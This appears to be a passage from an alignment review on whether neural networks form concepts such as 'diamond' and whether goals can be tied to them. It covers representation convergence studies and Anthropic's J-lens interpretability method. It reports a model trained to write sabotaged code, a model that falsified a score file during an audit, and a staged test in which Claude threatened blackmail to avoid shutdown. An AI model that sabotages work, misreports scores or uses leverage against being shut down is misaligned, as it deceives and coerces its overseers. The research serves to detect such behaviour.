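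*Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (Wentworth, 2020) defends a more careful version of Yudkowsky's method. Wentworth argues that computing power and data are becoming plentiful, so to find the hard parts of alignment he would assume unlimited computing power and data for prediction and ask what still goes wrong. He compares them to petrol stations, which are so common that someone driving from New York to Los Angeles can ignore them when planning the route, whereas the driver of an electric car has to plan around charging stations. He adds that this matches experience in machine learning, where good prediction alone would rarely solve a client's problem.

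In a reply, John Maxwell pointed out that some failures appear only in the limit. For example, no existing algorithm suffers from scheming inhabitants of the universal prior, and it is unclear whether every algorithm would have this problem at a large enough scale or whether it is a quirk of Solomonoff induction. Wentworth agreed that the failure of one unlimited algorithm doesn't make a problem hard. Designers with unlimited computing power don't have to use Solomonoff induction, and if avoiding it solves the problem, the problem was easy. A problem is a good candidate for being hard only when no known method solves it.

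Another commenter, Donald Hobson, values the unlimited case mainly as a starting point, rather than as a test of difficulty. Brute-force search is easier to invent than backpropagation, the method that trains neural networks, and an efficient algorithm often approaches some simple ideal as its resources grow. On this view, a reading rule for unlimited agents would be worth having even if it were far too slow to use.

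Ontology identification passes Wentworth's test for a candidate, since readable hypotheses, structural matching and learning from people all leave part of it unsolved. Passing doesn't show that the problem is impossible to solve, and Yudkowsky concedes on Arbital that it is "one of the problems more likely to be averted in practice". He has in mind an AI that carries out orders, runs on algorithms its programmers understand and doesn't improve itself. Such an AI's model might not change suddenly, and the AI might accept correction while the programmers worked out the details.

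Whether real systems are like this is an empirical question, and researchers can study it in trained neural networks. It involves three separate claims:

- The network contains a concept such as diamond.
- Designers can locate the concept.
- Designers can tie a goal to the concept, so that the goal still refers to diamonds when the system searches hard for high-scoring plans and when its model of the world changes.

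### Do networks arrive at the same concepts?

If very different networks develop the same internal structure, that structure probably reflects something outside them. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks trained on different data and tasks become more capable, their internal representations become more alike because they all approach the same statistical model of reality.

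One common test uses pictures with captions. For each picture, researchers find the ten others that a vision network represents most similarly. They do the same for each caption using a language network, then count how many of the ten match. With 1,024 pairs, two unrelated networks would share about 0.1 of the ten by chance. In early results, the overlap was well above chance and seemed to increase with better language models.

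*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the test with millions of pairs. Agreement about a small, fixed number of nearest neighbours fell, but agreement about the nearest 1% of the collection stayed stable. In a collection of a million, that 1% is 10,000 items, so the networks agreed much more about the general neighbourhood than about the closest match. In one example, the vision network's match was a car in the same pose, while the language network's match was a caption for the same model of car in any pose. If the same holds for stones, two networks might both group jewellery together but disagree about which pieces belong with diamonds. The paper also found that newer language models continued the upward trend only weakly.

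A high score can also come from the way researchers calculate it. Two networks with 30 layers each have 900 pairs of layers, and the best of 900 scores will look good even if the networks have nothing in common. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by comparing each score with those they got after shuffling the pairs. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) recounts that the upward trend then largely vanished for measures of the overall layout, which depend on how far apart items are, but survived for measures of which items are near each other.

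This correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting a maximum over layers can remove a trend in overall layout, so they regard global convergence as an open question. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares language models and finds the opposite of what Gröger and colleagues found, with strong agreement about the overall layout and weaker agreement about neighbours. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, find a mismatch between vision and language that no linear map can remove. They trace it to the data and expect it to persist at any scale.

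*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) casts doubt on treating similarity as evidence of shared concepts. It studies language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. On a scale where 1 means identical layouts, trained models scored 0.612 on average, but models with random weights scored 0.864. The random models have learned nothing, so their similarity must come from their shared architecture. The study attributes the similarity that remains after training to architecture and the statistics of the shared data. Work by Sutter and colleagues calls for similar caution, because they found algorithms in random networks when they used their most flexible maps.

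Researchers disagree about how to interpret the evidence for convergence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls that evidence overwhelming, but adds that there is no consensus on what the networks converge to. Even a perfect match between networks would therefore leave open the old question of what their representations refer to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this question with the disjunction problem in philosophy. If both diamonds and good fakes activate the same pattern, the pattern might stand for "diamond" and be wrong about the fakes, or it might stand for "diamond or good fake" and be right about both. Finding the same pattern in a second network doesn't help, because both readings fit that network equally well. The article suggests looking at how a system uses its representations in tasks, which is what the next experiment did.

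### Predicting orbits without Newton

Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be, and Isaac Newton later explained their orbits with a force. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network that learns to predict orbits also discovers the force that explains them. They used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next coordinates. Its predictions on new solar systems were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is the maximum.

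They then trained the network a little further to output the force on each planet, giving it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as examples. A network that already used something like force should have needed few examples, but this one did badly. In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, they searched for the formula that best described the network's answers. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to

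$$\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which distance makes no difference at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave Newton's law every time.

The data may explain part of the failure. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the coordinates contain little information about that mass. This might explain mistakes about mass, but not a formula that leaves out distance, since the network could calculate distance from the coordinates.

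Vafa and colleagues also tested the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing tiles on 64 squares. They trained networks only on lists of moves to predict the next one, and the networks' top prediction was legal about 90% of the time. To test whether the networks used the board in a new task, the researchers gave every board position a random label of 0 or 1 and trained each network on a few examples. A network that uses the board should give the same label to two games that reach the same position, and should often give different labels to games that reach different positions. This table compares networks first trained to predict moves with networks that started from random weights. A score of 1 is perfect.

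| Type of network | Same board treated alike: random start | Same board treated alike: after learning moves | Different boards told apart: random start | Different boards told apart: after learning moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

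Four of the five types became better at treating the same board alike, but all five became worse at telling different boards apart. Some of that decline means little, because a network that answers erratically will treat almost any two boards as different. But the transformer improved on neither measure.

All the networks were more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both. Networks trained to output the whole board often produced a wrong board that still allowed exactly the right set of moves. The networks had kept enough of the board to predict the next move but not the rest, just as an agent with one variable for "clear stone" would not distinguish diamond from zirconia.

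These networks were small, and each was trained on only one kind of data, so the results don't show that a large language model lacks concepts such as force or diamond. They do show that a system with limited computing power can make excellent predictions without learning the concept its designers expect. Designers can make that concept more likely to emerge by building in some of the structure. Vafa and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravity from a network whose architecture already contained Newton's laws of motion. Like using a readable hypothesis language, this approach depends on the designers having the right physics.

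Researchers usually look for a concept in a network by training a probe, a simple model that predicts something, such as the contents of a square on a game board, from the network's internal state. Vafa and colleagues point out that a probe can succeed by relying on information that the network itself never uses. Its success also depends on how the researchers describe the board. In earlier work on Othello, probes gave different results when pieces were labeled black or white than when the labels depended on whose turn it was. A better test is to change the internal state and see how the network's output changes.

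### Reading a language model's silent words

Language models have an advantage over AIXI's programs because their outputs are words with known meanings. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used this to label models' internal states. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

As the model processes a text, it keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each position in the text, and each of its layers updates these vectors. The method, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change to a vector in layer $\ell$ affects the vectors in the final layer, at that position and at later ones:

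$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector in layer $\ell$ at position $t$, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. The average runs over positions and a thousand texts, which removes effects peculiar to one text. Multiplying a vector by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's normal output step gives a ranked list of words that the vector tends to make the model produce, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the small set of states that these word patterns can describe.

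For instance, a model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the lens partway through the computation. Replacing the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), replacing "France" with "China" similarly changed the answers about capital, language, continent and currency. This experiment shows that the model used the "France" pattern, which a probe could have found without showing that the model used it.

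The researchers also split the model's full representation of various concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. They asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it, then swapped one of these parts for the corresponding part of another item's representation.

| What the researchers swapped | How often the new item reached the model's top five answers |
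|---|---|
| The lens patterns themselves | 88% |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% |
| The part outside the J-space | 5% |

The part inside the J-space accounts for only 6–7% of the variation in a concept's representation but has most of the effect on the answer. When the researchers also stopped the outside part from influencing the J-space indirectly, the outside part's effect fell to zero.

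This is the most encouraging result so far for designers who want to find a concept. The method doesn't require them to guess where the concept is or to train a flexible map that might create it. It can also show things that the model's output doesn't mention. When the model read code with a bug that nobody had pointed out, the lens showed "ERROR". When the model read the raw letters of a protein sequence, the lens showed the protein's function, which few of the people supervising a model could work out from the letters.

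Anthropic has also used the lens on models that were acting deceptively. Researchers had trained one model to write subtly sabotaged code, and on ordinary requests its lens showed "fake", "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud", even when the code looked unremarkable. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model edited a score file instead of improving its assigned system, and "manipulation" appeared in the lens as it wrote the false values.

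In all of these cases, the researchers could check the truth independently. They knew about the bug, could look up the protein, had planted the sabotage and could see the edited file. The 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge describes a harder case, in which a vault's camera shows a false picture and nobody outside the model knows. A word in the lens would be valuable evidence there, but nobody could confirm that it was right. The lens defines the pattern for "diamond" by the pattern's tendency to produce that word, so the pattern might track whether people would call something a diamond rather than whether it is one. The silent "fake" and "fraud" are some evidence that lens words aren't limited to what people watching the model would believe.

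The lens also misses a lot. In its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token (a word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary). Only a few dozen concepts fit in the J-space at once, and more than nine-tenths of the model's internal activity lies outside it. In one experiment, researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the representation they had labeled "Spanish" for "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and its example of a famous author in that language changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. So the model has more than one representation of the fact that the text is Spanish, and the one the researchers could label doesn't control everything the model does with that fact.

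### Can a goal depend on the concept?

The swaps are good evidence that researchers can locate some concepts in some language models, but much weaker evidence that a goal tied to one of those concepts would keep its meaning. *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, which treats natural latents as a way to translate between minds, distinguishes understanding a concept from using it in one's own goals. A system may track what people mean by "diamond" as a fact about people, much as an atheist can understand what a believer means by "sin". To pursue what people want, it must also connect its own goals to the concept.

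Suppose designers find a pattern that reliably responds to diamonds and give an agent a point for each plan whose predicted outcome activates it. The pattern also responds to one in 10,000 outcomes without diamonds. If the designers check 1,000 random outcomes without diamonds, they have a 90% chance of seeing no mistakes. But if the agent compares a million plans that produce no diamonds, about 100 of them will activate the pattern, and the agent will prefer those if they are easier than making a diamond. More computing power makes this worse because the agent can compare more plans. A concept that is accurate enough for answering questions may be too inaccurate to use as a goal.

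Gurnee and colleagues came closest to tying behaviour to a located concept, using a method they call counterfactual reflection training. They trained a model to state certain ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model's behaviour in uninterrupted tasks also improved, although they hadn't trained it directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the lens during those tasks, and most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed the patterns for these words. This shows that training can make behaviour depend on a concept people can name. The experiment didn't test whether that dependence would survive if an agent searched for plans that activate "honest" as strongly as possible.

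Good behaviour can also depend on a different concept from the one designers have in mind. In a staged test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It never threatened blackmail. But the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails, and when Anthropic's researchers removed the patterns related to being tested, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Someone who saw only the original results might have concluded that the model's restraint came entirely from its concept of harm.

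The evidence about what happens when the model changes is somewhat encouraging. The J-lens is a modest version of Arbital's proposed program for finding diamond again after every update, since researchers can recalculate the lens for each new network. Gurnee and colleagues also confirmed their main results on two other Claude models. But the same word may play a different role after an update. When a user mentions taking a dangerous dose of medicine without realizing the danger, "dangerous" appears in the finished model's lens while the model reads the message. In an earlier version, which had only learned to predict text, the word appeared only once the model began to write its reply. A goal tied to that word would have started to respond to different situations after the extra training, even though the label was the same.
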